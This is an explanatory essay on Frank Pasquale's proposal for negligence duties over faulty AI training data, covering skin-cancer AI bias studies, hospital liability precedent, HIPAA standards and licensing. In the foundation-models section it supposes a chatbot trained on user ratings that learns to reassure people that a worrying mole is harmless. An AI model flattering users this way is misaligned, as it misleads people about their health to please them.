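# Frank Pasquale's "Data-Informed Duties in AI Development": legal duties of care over training data

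## Pasquale's proposal and its place in his work

*Data-Informed Duties in AI Development* is an article by the American law professor Frank Pasquale, published in the Columbia Law Review in November 2019. It is about machine learning, in which AI finds patterns in examples (the training data) and applies them to new cases, and about who should pay when bad examples lead to harm. Pasquale calls data faulty if they are inaccurate or inappropriate for the use a firm makes of them. He argues that courts can require a firm that relies on faulty data to compensate the people it harms. A firm that does this repeatedly or wilfully should also pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. He also argues that regulators should set standards for collecting, analysing and using data, because most judges are generalists with no training in data science. Judges could then consult these standards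 when deciding whether a firm took enough care.

Pasquale's proposal belongs to tort law, under which courts award money for civil wrongs, and mostly to the tort of negligence. A negligence claimant has to prove duty, breach, causation and harm. Suppose a driver reads a text message, runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg. Drivers owe a duty of care to other people on the road, and this driver breached it by looking at a phone. The breach caused the collision, which left the cyclist with a broken leg, hospital bills and lost wages. If any of the four elements is missing, the claim fails. If the driver had hit nobody, there would be no harm to sue over, although the police could still issue a fine.

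Traffic codes and fines, driving tests and brake standards are forms of regulation. They apply before anyone gets hurt and even if no one does, while tort law mostly applies after an injury. But the prospect of a lawsuit also makes people careful in advance, and Pasquale credits tort law with both righting past wrongs and letting people plan their lives. A breach is much harder to identify when the defendant is not a driver but a company whose skin-cancer software learned mostly from pictures of white patients, a worry Pasquale takes from physicians and computer scientists. Nobody has a rule of thumb for handling training data carefully that is as plain as watching the road, and Pasquale wants regulators to help supply one.

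### Courts and agencies together

Pasquale wrote the article for the Columbia Law Review's 2019 symposium, "Common Law for the Age of AI". Common law is the law that judges develop case by case, and in the United States it covers much of tort, contract and property. Some other contributors were mainly concerned with how to understand AI systems. Katherine Strandburg, for instance, wrote in the same issue about automated decision tools whose operation is hard for people to understand or explain.

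The keynote speaker was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the Supreme Court of California. In *A Common Law for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argued that judge-made law already governs what firms may do with AI and will continue to do so even if legislatures never pass AI statutes. He called this law the "ultimate regulatory backstop" and cited Pasquale's article for the point that agency rules and common law interact, with powerful effects in particular fields.

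Pasquale writes that judges alone cannot respond adequately to AI, partly because they lack expertise and partly because too few cases will produce rulings. Courts clarify duties by publishing opinions, but he expects most AI disputes to settle out of court, as data security disputes do, leaving few opinions to publish.

Pasquale's first reason for keeping a role for the courts, rather than leaving the matter to an agency, is that two systems give injured people more ways to seek accountability. Someone whom a regulator ignores can still sue. He therefore warns against both deregulation and premature pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces claims under state law. Cuéllar's keynote includes an example of the arrangement Pasquale favours. A Senate bill on self-driving cars preserved the rule that a company can be liable under state common law even if it meets a federal safety standard.

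His second reason is that automation will spread expertise and power fairly only if the law gives individuals a lasting incentive to understand and control the AI supply chain; otherwise large firms will impose predictable harms on consumers and workers. In the 2019 text he asserts this more than he argues for it. Liability clearly gives a firm a motive to understand its data, but it is harder to see how it gives one to a nurse or a warehouse worker. Pasquale did not really fill this gap until his next book.

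He also expects tort and regulation to strengthen each other. An egregious failure brings lawsuits, the lawsuits build support for regulation, and regulation raises the level of care that firms must meet. His evidence comes from health privacy, where federal rules sit alongside state claims for breach of confidentiality. Many industries that use AI lack such an established regulator, so the loop might stall at the first step there.

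### Shell companies, persons and blank slates

Pasquale fears that firms will use AI to avoid responsibility, much as owners can use a shell company, a firm with little or no business of its own, to shield themselves from debts and blame. He writes that the "perfect technology of irresponsible profit" would be a robot that earns money for a firm while taking over the legal burdens the firm would normally bear. He quotes the AI ethics expert Joanna Bryson, who says AI "would be the ultimate shell company".

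Legal personhood lets the law treat a corporation as a holder of rights and duties that can own property and be sued. If an AI system had that status, an injured person might have to sue the system instead of its makers. The system would own only the assets its makers had given it, and on Bryson's view nobody can build an AI that cares about obeying the law, so a judgment against it might not compensate the victim or deter future harm. Pasquale says cautiously that any personhood proposal "should be considered in this light", but his conclusion goes further and favours discouraging any AI whose actions do not trace directly back to people who can answer for them. He does not discuss requiring owners to fund or insure the artificial person, which would at least address the worry about compensation.

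Firms can already limit their liability by contract, which is a more ordinary method than legal personhood for AI. Pasquale points to the "hold harmless" clauses in contracts for electronic health records, which can protect a software vendor even after repeated warnings about an error that injures or kills patients. He thinks AI developers also benefit from the common intuitions that Microsoft is not to blame for a ransom note typed in Word, because the program is a blank slate, and that parents are not responsible for their children's crimes, because children are independent. Pasquale rejects both excuses for AI because its developers know too much about the risks. By 2019 they had a decade of research on how algorithms go wrong, and a much older warning in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses in the 1980s. That knowledge matters in negligence law, where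 it is hard to fault a firm for a danger that nobody could have foreseen.

Old doctrines fit AI only if it is a fairly ordinary technology, and in 2019 Pasquale held that it was. He argued that its statistical methods had undergone "evolution, not revolution", that larger sources of data had widened their use, and that a company deploying them could fail in many of the same ways as a company with older machines. Cuéllar left the question open, sketching one future of gradual change and another in which many people form deep emotional attachments to AI systems and machines make major decisions with almost no human involvement. A few years later, Pasquale and the data-protection scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri described part of that second future, reporting the distress of Replika users when Italy's data protection authority prohibited the companion chatbot (Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing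 high-risk artificial intelligence*). "Evolution, not revolution" is now a badly outdated description of the technology. The legal argument holds up better because it depends only on some firm having decided what to train the system on.

### The idea before and after 2019

Pasquale wrote about corporate secrecy before he turned to training data. *The Black Box Society* (2015) is about the hidden methods firms use to judge and rank people in reputation, search and finance. According to the Knight Institute's biography, *Frank Pasquale*, the book calls for more vigorous enforcement of competition and consumer protection law. In the 2019 article, he draws on the book for the idea that American health-privacy rules could serve as a model for other kinds of data. He later cited another page of it as an early proposal for licensing, which would require firms to get permission first.

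The next step was a 2017 essay, "Toward a Fourth Law of Robotics", published in the same volume of the Ohio State Law Journal as a lecture by the law professor Jack Balkin. Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics bind the robots. Balkin (2016) argued that the real laws of robotics are the legal principles that govern the people who use robots, and he called the mistake of crediting a machine with its own intentions the "homunculus fallacy". Pasquale added a concern with attribution, the ability to say whose act a machine's act was. In a 2019 footnote, he summarizes the essay as arguing that very high levels of autonomy should be illegal if any harm is foreseeable. This ban would apply before anyone had been injured.

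*New Laws of Robotics* (2020) turned the fourth law into a set. Robotic systems and AI, in Pasquale's wording:

1. "should complement professionals, not replace them";
2. "should not counterfeit humanity";
3. "should not intensify zero-sum arms races";
4. "must always indicate the identity of their creator(s), controller(s), and owner(s)".

The first law supplies what the 2019 article lacked, an account of how individuals might keep some control over AI. Pasquale would keep doctors, teachers and other professionals at the point where AI meets the public, and part of their work would be to ensure good data collection and report errors. The fourth law continues the argument about shell companies. In *The New Laws of Robotics*, a short essay on the book for Brooklyn Law School, Pasquale allows that accidents with "out of control" robots may be unavoidable but insists that some person or entity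 should still be responsible for them. He adds that somebody who hacks into a robot and disables its built-in constraints becomes responsible for what it then does. Ben Shneiderman, in *Humanizing Automation*, his review of the book for Issues in Science and Technology, takes the fourth law to mean that the creators or owners of a self-driving car always remain responsible for it. The law binds the firm in advance and also helps a claimant, who cannot sue without knowing whom to sue.

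In *Federalism in the Algorithmic Age*, a review in the Duke Law & Technology Review, Squitieri admires Pasquale's account of the dangers but finds little detail on who would enforce these laws. Pasquale relies mainly on federal regulators, such as independent agencies on the New Deal model. Squitieri thinks this fits poorly with the book's warning of a "mental monoculture" if a few programmers displace the varied judgement of many professionals. A single set of federal rules would also centralise judgement, whereas states could try different approaches and check federal power.

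Squitieri's objection applies less to the 2019 article than to the book. Negligence in the United States is largely state law, and in the article agencies inform a standard that state courts continue to apply. Squitieri himself notes that the book lists "sweeping preemption" among its "Four Horsemen of Irresponsibility", because Pasquale worries that some proposals would shrink the courts' role in assigning blame for negligence. Pasquale turned next to licensing, and a national licensing agency would be much more exposed to the objection.

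### From compensation to permission

In *Licensure as Data Governance* (September 2021), Pasquale proposed that firms certify that their data practices meet requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability before they begin. This would reverse the current presumption, under which policymakers tend to assume that a firm's data practices are legal and investigate only on suspicion. He would begin with the largest firms and their most troubling practices. For example, a firm that held sensitive data on more than a million people might have to demonstrate basic security before it collected more. Accuracy and appropriateness were also the two tests in his 2019 article, but the 2021 proposal makes them conditions for starting work rather than grounds for damages.

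Pasquale argues that the change is needed because enforcement after the fact has failed. Fines are trivial for the biggest companies. Trade secrecy, nondisclosure agreements and technical complexity hide most misuse from regulators, and even people whom a firm has clearly wronged may find it difficult or impossible to get redress in court. He cites a program that predicted from writing samples, with 75 per cent accuracy, who would develop Alzheimer's disease. An insurer or employer could quietly use such a prediction to turn someone away, and that person might never learn why, which makes a lawsuit a poor remedy. Licensing faces a legal difficulty in the United States, where firms claim a free-speech right to gather and analyse data. Pasquale answers that a licence would resemble a parade permit, which balances expression against public safety.

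In *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), Malgieri and Pasquale extended the idea from data to AI systems, proposing that high-risk models be presumed unlawful until the developer justifies them. Their 2023 article developed this into a licensing scheme, under which a developer would have to prove that its system is not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate. This would shift the burden of proof, which in negligence falls on the injured person, to the firm, and would apply even if nobody had been injured. Malgieri and Pasquale argue that money cannot remedy some of the wrongs AI can cause, and that litigation often drags on for years without setting a useful precedent before the major damage occurs. They also use the Replika episode to argue that once many people depend on an unlawful product, a regulator does harm whether it bans the product or leaves it alone.

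The texts suggest that Pasquale shifted his emphasis from liability to licensing without abandoning liability. He calls the 2021 proposals "an extension" of the 2019 article and asks for licences in addition to enforcement after the fact. A note in the 2023 article likewise describes licensing as a complement to tort and audit. Requiring permission beforehand was not a new idea for him either, given the licensing page of 2015 and the ban of 2017. The 2019 article is the exception in giving courts the leading role, probably in part because of a symposium on the common law. The order in which the institutions act did change. In 2019 the agency helps the court decide a case, whereas from 2021 the agency decides first and the court deals with whatever it fails to stop. The later approach requires far more of the agency, but both licensing articles leave the estimate of its resources to later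 work.

Pasquale's most recent book, *Data Access and AI Explainability* (2025), turns to the people whom AI systems judge. It examines their rights to see the data a company holds about them and to get meaningful information about how the company used those data. Pasquale still worries about "inaccurate or inappropriate data", but he now treats discrimination as a separate problem that can remain when all the data are accurate and relevant. He also still prefers rules that stop troubling uses of technology to "merely punishing wrongdoers ex post". Yet access rights also help people who want to sue, and he reports that consumers have used their own data to bring claims over allegedly fraudulent sales of securities. Companies are lobbying to narrow these rights, and in Europe at least one credit bureau has invoked trade secrecy to limit them.

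## How to tell whether training data are faulty

Access to a company's data helps an injured person only if someone can show what is wrong with the data. In the first part of his 2019 article, Pasquale surveys the ways data can be faulty. A judge could use this survey as a checklist, though he did not write it as one. Data are inaccurate if they misstate the facts. They are inappropriate if a firm should not have used them for its intended purpose, even if every entry is correct.

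### Inaccurate data

Most of Pasquale's examples of inaccurate data come from medicine, where he relies on the law professor Sharona Hoffman and the computer scientist Andy Podgurski. Busy doctors and nurses enter much of the data, and different record systems use different vocabularies. The abbreviation "MS" can mean mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), multiple sclerosis, morphine sulfate or magnesium sulfate. If a developer pools records from several hospitals without resolving these ambiguities, the software may treat patients who received morphine as patients with multiple sclerosis. Comparing a sample of entries with the original charts could catch the error, but Pasquale complains that people often treat this kind of work as menial.

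Measurement bias comes from faulty equipment or software, or from human error in collecting the data. Suppose a hospital scale adds two kilograms to every patient's weight. Weighing more patients on it would not correct the bias, because every reading would be too high by the same amount.

Confounding, which is harder to spot, occurs when a third factor produces a link between two things and a model treats that link as cause and effect. Pasquale borrows an example from the physician Dhruv Khullar, in which poorer patients do worse after organ transplants. A model trained on their results may predict that poorer patients benefit less and recommend against treating them. Poverty does not damage the new organ directly, but it may make follow-up care or healthy food harder to get. In that case, Pasquale would rather pay for transport and nutrition than move the patient down the waiting list.

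The hospital's records in this example may contain no wrong entries, so "inaccurate" is a slightly odd word for them. An audit of the entries would miss the mistake, which is in the conclusion about causes. A court would have to ask what the developer did to find out why the outcomes differed. Better data could not settle whether access to scarce organs should be equal. Pasquale adds that even if poorer patients really did survive for less time, all else being equal, society might still prefer equal access.

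### Inappropriate data

Data are often inappropriate because they do not represent the people a system will judge. Police who patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily find a larger share of the crime there, and software that learns from their records can send them back to the same streets. A firm that has mostly hired male managers may build a hiring tool that associates success with being male. The writer Caroline Criado Perez has documented that medical researchers too often treat the male body as the default. Researchers can fix this by studying more women, but adding arrest records from the same patrols would not make the policing data fairer.

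Other data are inappropriate because of how a firm got them. Pasquale imagines a hiring algorithm that uses medical records from a data breach to predict which applicants will fall ill. He considers this use suspect even if the predictions are right and the illness would affect the applicant's work. He concedes that the US Supreme Court has protected some uses of illegally obtained information, but that protection depends on a public interest, which he does not think secretly ranking job applicants would serve.

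Pasquale's last group is suspect inferences about people. Researchers have claimed to read sexual orientation, intelligence and criminality from photographs of faces, and one company said it could spot terrorists and paedophiles. Pasquale objects that such systems cross from objective analysis into moral judgement, and that the people they classify deserve a chance to understand and contest the result. He adds in a footnote that the sources of the photographs may explain the results of the study on criminal faces, so the software may have learned to tell two collections of pictures apart. Checking for this would rule out some of these claims, but the moral objection would remain even if a system predicted well.

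Pasquale says that results based on unrepresentative data should be "clearly qualified", and that nobody should use a system on everyone without some sense of how its training set compares with the people it will classify. He does not demand perfectly representative data, but he thinks firms should answer for predictable errors, particularly if they hid the limits of their data.

### Skin-cancer software

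In 2019 Pasquale had little direct evidence for his main medical example. He cited a mostly German study in which a neural network detected potentially cancerous lesions better than 58 dermatologists. His concern that such technology might work less well for patients with darker skin rested on a warning by Adewole Adamson and Avery Smith. He supported this concern by citing face recognition, where researchers had already documented worse results for people of colour.

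Later evidence gives less support to the claim that AI beats dermatologists. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, pooled 11 studies with more than 2,500 participants and found that AI and dermatologists performed about equally well, though many of the studies had a high risk of bias in how they selected patients.

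Measurements now support the warning about skin colour. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021) collected 440 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics. A biopsy had confirmed every diagnosis. They matched patients with dark skin to patients with light skin by diagnosis, sex and age as far as they could, then ran three existing programs on the photographs. The table gives each program's area under the curve, which measures how well it ranks malignant lesions above benign ones, with 1 being perfect and 0.5 no better than chance.

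| Program | Developer's own test data | Light skin, Stanford | Dark skin, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

DeepDerm caught 69 per cent of the cancers on light skin and 23 per cent of those on dark skin. But all three programs did far worse on light skin than in their original tests, and that drop is larger than the gap between light and dark skin. The Stanford pictures included rare diseases and many ambiguous lesions, since doctors seldom biopsy a mole that is obviously harmless. When the researchers removed the rare diseases, the gap in scores disappeared for ModelDerm, which was trained on white and Asian patients, but remained for the other two programs, which were trained on mostly white patients.

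*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022) reports that further training on the team's enlarged collection of 656 images closed the performance gap between light and dark skin. This is good evidence that the original data were at fault, especially as the 2021 study had tried three training methods designed to reduce such gaps without new data, and none had worked. The researchers also compared dermatologists' diagnoses with biopsy results and found more mistakes on dark skin. Dermatologists often label training data, so if a collection has few pictures of dark skin, those pictures may also be mislabeled more often, which would make the collection inaccurate as well as inappropriate.

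Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, reviewed 18 studies and found average scores of 0.89 for lighter skin and 0.82 for darker skin. The difference between specialist clinics (0.90) and smartphones (0.81) was slightly larger. Only six of the 18 studies reported results by skin tone.

Some researchers think it matters more when training data lack certain diseases than when they lack certain skin tones. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) tested a Google model on 2,500 cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its errors were associated with certain skin conditions but not with patients' demographic characteristics. However, only 63 of the cases with a recorded skin type, about 4 per cent, fell into the two darkest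 categories, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between skin tones.

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the two explanations. They measured the balanced accuracy of a model trained on skin cancers (the share of each category it classifies correctly, averaged across categories). This fell from 0.62 on the types of cancer it was trained on to 0.21 on a collection dominated by rashes, infections and other conditions largely absent from its training data. On a separate set of cancer and benign images, the best and worst skin-tone groups differed by only 0.14, and the model did worst on the lightest skin. The skin-tone test used just 55 to 77 images per group, which they admit is too few for strong conclusions.

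The training data would be faulty under either explanation, but a claimant would have to identify the right fault. If software misses a dark-skinned patient's infection because its developer trained it only on images of cancers, adding images of cancers on dark skin would not have helped. Developers may also find it difficult to check for gaps, because large skin-image collections often lack labels for skin tone. The usual labels come from the Fitzpatrick scale, and *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* points out that its designers meant it to classify sensitivity to sunlight.

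Regulators have begun to qualify results in roughly the way Pasquale wanted. The FDA's *DEN230008* (2024), the American device regulator's record for a skin-cancer detector called DermaSensor, warns that there are fewer data on how well the device detects melanoma in patients with darker skin. Doctors should therefore rely mainly on their own concern when deciding whether to refer these patients. In England, hospitals can let an AI system called DERM assess some skin lesions on its own, but NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recommends a second read for patients with black or brown skin. DERM's results for these patients look similar so far to its results for others, but these patients account for only around 3 per cent of the data, according to *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*, draft guidance from NICE, which advises the health service on new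 technologies.

### Choi's three categories

Pasquale's "inappropriate" data include problems as different as a shortage of women in medical trials and a stolen medical file. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Bryan Choi, a professor of law and computer science, cites Pasquale and divides faulty data into incorrect, insufficient and illegitimate. Incorrect data largely match Pasquale's inaccurate data. Insufficient data leave out part of the world, such as women or people with darker faces. Illegitimate data are those a developer should not use, or should not have obtained in that way. The division is useful because collecting more data can cure insufficiency, but collecting more stolen files adds to the illegitimacy. Confounding does not obviously fit any of the three categories, since the transplant records could be correctly labelled, plentiful and lawfully obtained.

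Choi examines how data are prepared because the amount of judgement involved affects which liability rule he prefers. Labelling takes judgement. If a firm lets its labellers invent their own labels, they will use them inconsistently and tend to write "bird" where "sparrow" would be more informative. The makers of ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million pictures, avoided this by starting with an existing scheme of labels and finding pictures to fit. Medical labels can require more expertise. Daneshjou and colleagues used an extra laboratory stain to decide whether a borderline growth counted as malignant.

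Cleaning data also involves choices. Developers remove duplicates, correct typing errors, convert units and deal with extreme values. An extreme value might be a typing error, or it might come from a patient with a rare condition, in which case deleting that patient's record would make the data less representative. Choi says small errors can become invisible in a large data set, but systematic ones continue to cause trouble. He also thinks much of this work is tedious enough for firms to give it to low-skilled workers, and that standard labels and certified data sets could remove much of the guesswork.

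Many developers reuse other people's data sets or rely on "found" data that someone gathered for another purpose. In the skin-cancer studies, for example, the 10,015 images in the HAM10000 collection trained one of the programs that Daneshjou and colleagues tested in 2021 and helped train the model that Kunwor and colleagues tested in 2026. A gap in a popular collection can therefore affect many products, whose developers chose the collection even though they did not create the gap. Developers also stretch small data sets by rotating or flipping the pictures. This adds no new skin tones, and Choi warns that careless use of these techniques greatly increases the risk of error.

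Choi also usefully distinguishes objections that better procedure can resolve from those it cannot. A firm that failed to get consent, pay a copyright holder or remove people's names could have done so. But critics of predictive policing argue that past discrimination has shaped the arrest records, so no procedure would make them fit to guide future patrols. Pasquale's example of breached medical records raises both kinds of objection. The applicants could in principle have consented to the firm having their files, but many people would still think it wrong to turn someone away because of a predicted illness.

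### Foundation models

So far the developer has known what the system was for. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that a firm first trains on very large, broad datasets and then adapts to many tasks. In the first stage, the model typically learns without human labels, by predicting missing words or comparing images. *The Foundry Problem*, a March 2026 post from Stanford Law School, describes Common Crawl as the usual starting point. It is a copy of about four billion web pages, with duplicates removed but no other quality filtering.

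Even accuracy is an unclear test of training data. A web page claiming that lemon juice cures melanoma is wrong about medicine, but it is an accurate record of what somebody wrote, and a model may need to be trained on such claims to recognise and correct them. Whether the page makes the data faulty depends on how the developer uses it.

It is even harder to judge whether data are "representative". Pasquale would compare the data with the group that the system classifies, but a foundation model has no single such group. It makes more sense to judge representativeness separately for each use. A company that builds a skin-cancer app on a foundation model can test the app on patients like those who will use it, even if it never sees the original training data. Neither the web nor the world's population would be an adequate standard for comparison. Choi quotes a warning by Emily Bender and colleagues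 that treating web text as representative of all humanity risks perpetuating dominant viewpoints. A perfectly proportional sample of the world's population would still contain very few pictures of a rare cancer on dark skin.

Such tests have given conflicting results for GPT-4o, a now outdated OpenAI model. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* (Shah and Agarwal, 2026) tested ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, on 102 of the Stanford images. It named the right condition for 10 of 34 images of the lightest skin and 6 of 34 of the darkest, but flagged 53 per cent of cancers in both groups. The review *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* summarises a larger test, on 324 images, that found significantly lower accuracy for melanoma on darker skin.

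*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports the most difficult result for a theory based on training data. GPT-4o did about equally well on light and dark skin until the researchers added example cases to the prompt. It then did better on darker skin and worse on lighter skin. The training data had not changed, so the disparity came from how people used the model.

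The Stanford post separates "structural" defects, which arise in the first stage of training, from "instructional" ones, which come from later training, prompts or a poor choice of use. According to the post, no one further down the chain can repair structural defects. The skin-cancer research supports this only in part. Kunwor and colleagues left each model unchanged and trained a small classifier on top of it. With ten examples per category, a foundation model for dermatology reached a balanced accuracy of 0.41 on the unfamiliar conditions, while the narrow cancer model stayed at about 0.2, so a poor starting point limited what later work could achieve. But they did not try retraining the whole model, and further training closed the skin-tone gap in the 2022 study. A court would therefore have to consider whether the particular defect could be repaired.

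Some harms from foundation models involve no false data. For example, a model can memorise and repeat a private telephone number, which does more harm if the number is correct. Choi's category of illegitimate data covers this case reasonably well. His account of hallucination, in which a language model makes up facts, is less convincing. He attributes it to insufficient data, but the survey he cites also lists developers' training and modelling choices as causes.

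Later training can cause harm too. Suppose a firm rewards a chatbot for answers that users rate highly, and the chatbot learns to reassure people who want to hear that a mole is harmless. The ratings would correctly record what users liked. One could call them inappropriate data for a medical adviser, but the real mistake was to reward popularity. Misuse fits Pasquale's categories even less well. Someone can upload a colleague's photograph to make fake pornography even if the training data never included a picture of the colleague. The colleague would have to complain about something other than the training data, such as the lack of a safeguard against that use.

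## How to set the standard of care for data

To prove negligence, a claimant has to show both that the data were faulty and that the firm took less care than the law required, because even a careful firm can end up with faulty data. A judge has to decide how much care the law required. In the second and third parts of his article, Pasquale looks to hospitals for a standard. Courts have already defined what a hospital owes its patients, and health regulators have long had rules about data.

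### A hospital's four duties

Pasquale's main precedent is Thompson v. Nason Hospital, a 1991 decision of the Pennsylvania Supreme Court. The court held that a hospital has a duty to keep patients safe that is separate from its doctors' duties. Lawyers call a breach of this duty corporate negligence. The duty matters when something goes wrong and the hospital, its staff and the makers of its devices can each point to a contract and blame another.

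The court listed four parts of the duty and said there could be more. Pasquale applies only two of the four to AI, so the table adds plausible counterparts for the other two.

| Hospital's duty in Thompson | Counterpart for an AI firm | Who draws the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Use reasonable care to keep facilities and equipment safe and adequate | Take care in choosing sources of data | Pasquale |
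| Select and retain only competent physicians | Give labelling and cleaning to people competent to do it | An extension of his argument |
| Oversee everyone who practises medicine within its walls | Supervise automated systems and the people who run them, including in tests outside the lab | Pasquale |
| Adopt and enforce adequate rules to ensure quality care | Adopt and enforce rules for accepting, correcting and retiring data sets | An extension of his argument |

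Pasquale suggests that firms could use workplace monitoring technology to reduce bias in data collection and keep the people overseeing AI alert. He concedes that this could lead to excessive surveillance of workers. He also warns, in discussing self-driving cars, that people are bad at backup jobs that rarely need their attention. A firm would therefore not meet the duty just by assigning someone to watch the system.

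Pasquale thinks the hospital standard suits other industries because software increasingly puts customers in the position of patients, who have much less knowledge and power than the provider. That imbalance is a good reason to protect customers, but it does not give a developer the control a hospital has. Thompson concerns a patient's safety "while at the hospital", where the hospital chooses the doctors and can inspect the equipment. A developer may sell its software to a clinic it never visits, which uses it on patients the developer knows nothing about. Hospitals can also check a physician's licence, but there is no equivalent for data engineers. The comparison works best for a company that runs its own system and deals directly with the people it affects.

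### Agency rules as evidence

A court that accepts the comparison must still decide what "reasonable care" in choosing data means, and it will find few earlier rulings to consult if AI disputes settle as often as Pasquale expects. He cites the law professor William McGeveran, who found that courts hearing data security cases "almost never reach the merits". Most privacy cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, have also ended in settlements. But the agency pursued them for long enough that the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Daniel Solove consider the results the most influential body of privacy regulation in the country. Pasquale did not expect Congress to create a new agency for AI, but he argued that existing ones already had the power to gather and publish information that would help courts.

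Pasquale takes HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, as his model for how a court might use an agency's rules. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, but when they sue under state law for breach of confidentiality, some courts let them use HIPAA to show how careful the defendant should have been. In Bonney v. Stephens Memorial Hospital (2011), Maine's highest court said HIPAA standards may be admissible for this purpose, like professional codes of conduct. A North Carolina appeals court took a similar view in Acosta v. Byrum (2006).

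Appeals courts in Kentucky (Young v. Carran, 2008) and Ohio (Sheldon v. Kettering Health Network, 2015) refused to treat a HIPAA violation as negligence per se, which would make breaking the rule a breach of duty in itself. Suppose a clinic's staff share one password, and a receptionist uses it to read a neighbour's file. If HIPAA is only evidence of the standard of care, the neighbour can show the jury what it requires, and the clinic can argue that it still took reasonable care. Under negligence per se, the clinic would lose that argument once the neighbour proved the violation. Pasquale cites the two cases as contrary authority, but they barely weaken his proposal, since he wants regulation to inform the standard of care and does not need a violation to prove breach by itself.

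A bigger difficulty is that these cases are about privacy. HIPAA's security rules are partly meant to protect data from hackers and other corrupting influences, and Pasquale calls it a "logical extension" for agencies to make AI firms verify the quality and accuracy of their data. That is a large extension, because a hospital can keep a record secure even if a nurse typed the wrong weight into it. The cases show how a court could use a data-quality rule, but an agency would still have to write one.

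### The 2020 voice database

Pasquale would start with data provenance, the record of where data came from and who has held it. He says best practice under HIPAA is for a healthcare organisation to record the source of any data it receives and every transfer it makes to another organisation or contractor. The recipients do the same, so anyone who finds an error can trace it to its source and work out who else has the bad data.

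Pasquale's example is voice recognition software, which may understand some accents better than others. He supposes that the databases of 2025 are much more inclusive than those of 2020. A vendor that still uses a 2020 database in 2025 for "mission-critical applications" may deserve blame for ignoring what people have learned about its limits. But if the vendor kept no adequate record of its sources, nobody would know where to look for the problem. Pasquale had a mild form of this difficulty himself when he had to ask on Twitter where Google got the voices for Duplex, a feature of its digital assistant.

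Suppose an ambulance service uses the vendor's software to transcribe emergency calls, and an ambulance goes to the wrong street because the software misinterpreted a caller's accent. The record would have to show which version of the database the vendor used and whether it added newer recordings. It would also have to describe the speakers, because the date of a database doesn't show whose accents are missing. To show what the vendor knew, the caller would need the vendor's test results and any complaints from customers. Such a file would contain much more than a list of sources and transfers, and a firm may worry that keeping it will help people sue.

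By 2020 a vendor had good reason to check. That year, Allison Koenecke and colleagues published a study that tested speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. On average, the systems got about 35 per cent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. Those figures make the general risk foreseeable, but they don't measure how a different product performed in 2025. For that, the caller would need tests of the vendor's own system on similar voices.

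The age of the database alone would not prove carelessness, because the newer databases might cover the caller's accent no better. But if a much better one was available at a modest price, the vendor would struggle to justify keeping the old one, even if its competitors had kept it too. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach, because a receiver would have cost little compared with the lost cargo.

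The cost of updating a voice system includes retraining. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2024) observes that retraining may be worth the money to society but not to the firm paying for it, particularly if the errors fall mostly on some users. Liability makes the firm bear more of the cost of those errors. A vendor that still could not afford to retrain could send unclear calls to a human operator or stop selling the software to ambulance services. A smart speaker that plays the wrong song would justify much less expense.

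Pasquale expects vendors to resist such standards and instead offer disclaimers that leave users to correct for faults in the data. He replies that courts in food-poisoning cases have recognised consumers' "reasonable expectation" that ingredients will be pure and appropriate. The comparison is stronger for someone like the caller, who never saw the disclaimer and could not have tested the software, than for the ambulance service, which could have read the warning and bought something else. A precise warning about accents should count in the vendor's favour, but if the vendor knew that ambulance services were relying on the software anyway, a court could reasonably expect more than a warning.

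### Certification and reporting

Some AI devices may also need the kind of certification and testing that the US government applies to electronic health records, "albeit minimally", as Pasquale puts it. Under the 2009 HITECH Act, the federal health department must ensure that this software meets basic requirements. A 2015 lawsuit accused eClinicalWorks, a maker of health-record software, of failing to comply with federal requirements and hiding flaws in its product. The company settled for $155 million in 2017. Later that year, a class action sought nearly $1 billion, alleging that the software had compromised millions of patients' records.

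The 2015 suit relied on the False Claims Act, which protects the government from paying false claims. Pasquale calls this form of liability a "bellwether" for AI vendors with government contracts. It gives them a strong reason to tell the truth about their products, but an injured patient would still need a separate claim. Because eClinicalWorks settled, the case gave later courts no ruling on how careful a software company should be.

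Certification mostly evaluates a product before anyone uses it. Pasquale also wants standard reporting of what AI does once it is in use. He discusses Facebook's algorithm for identifying suicidal users, which could lead staff to call the police. If firms reported successful and mistaken interventions in the same way, policymakers could compare the programs and stop the bad ones early. A court could also use these figures to ask why a firm kept using a system with far more false alarms than its competitors' systems.

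In a current Medicare pilot, AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on health AI, cites records from the pilot in Texas obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore reversed more than half of the cases the AI had not approved. The figures do not show whether bad training data were responsible, but an investigator could use them to decide where to look. It took a lawsuit to get them, whereas Pasquale wants reporting to be routine.

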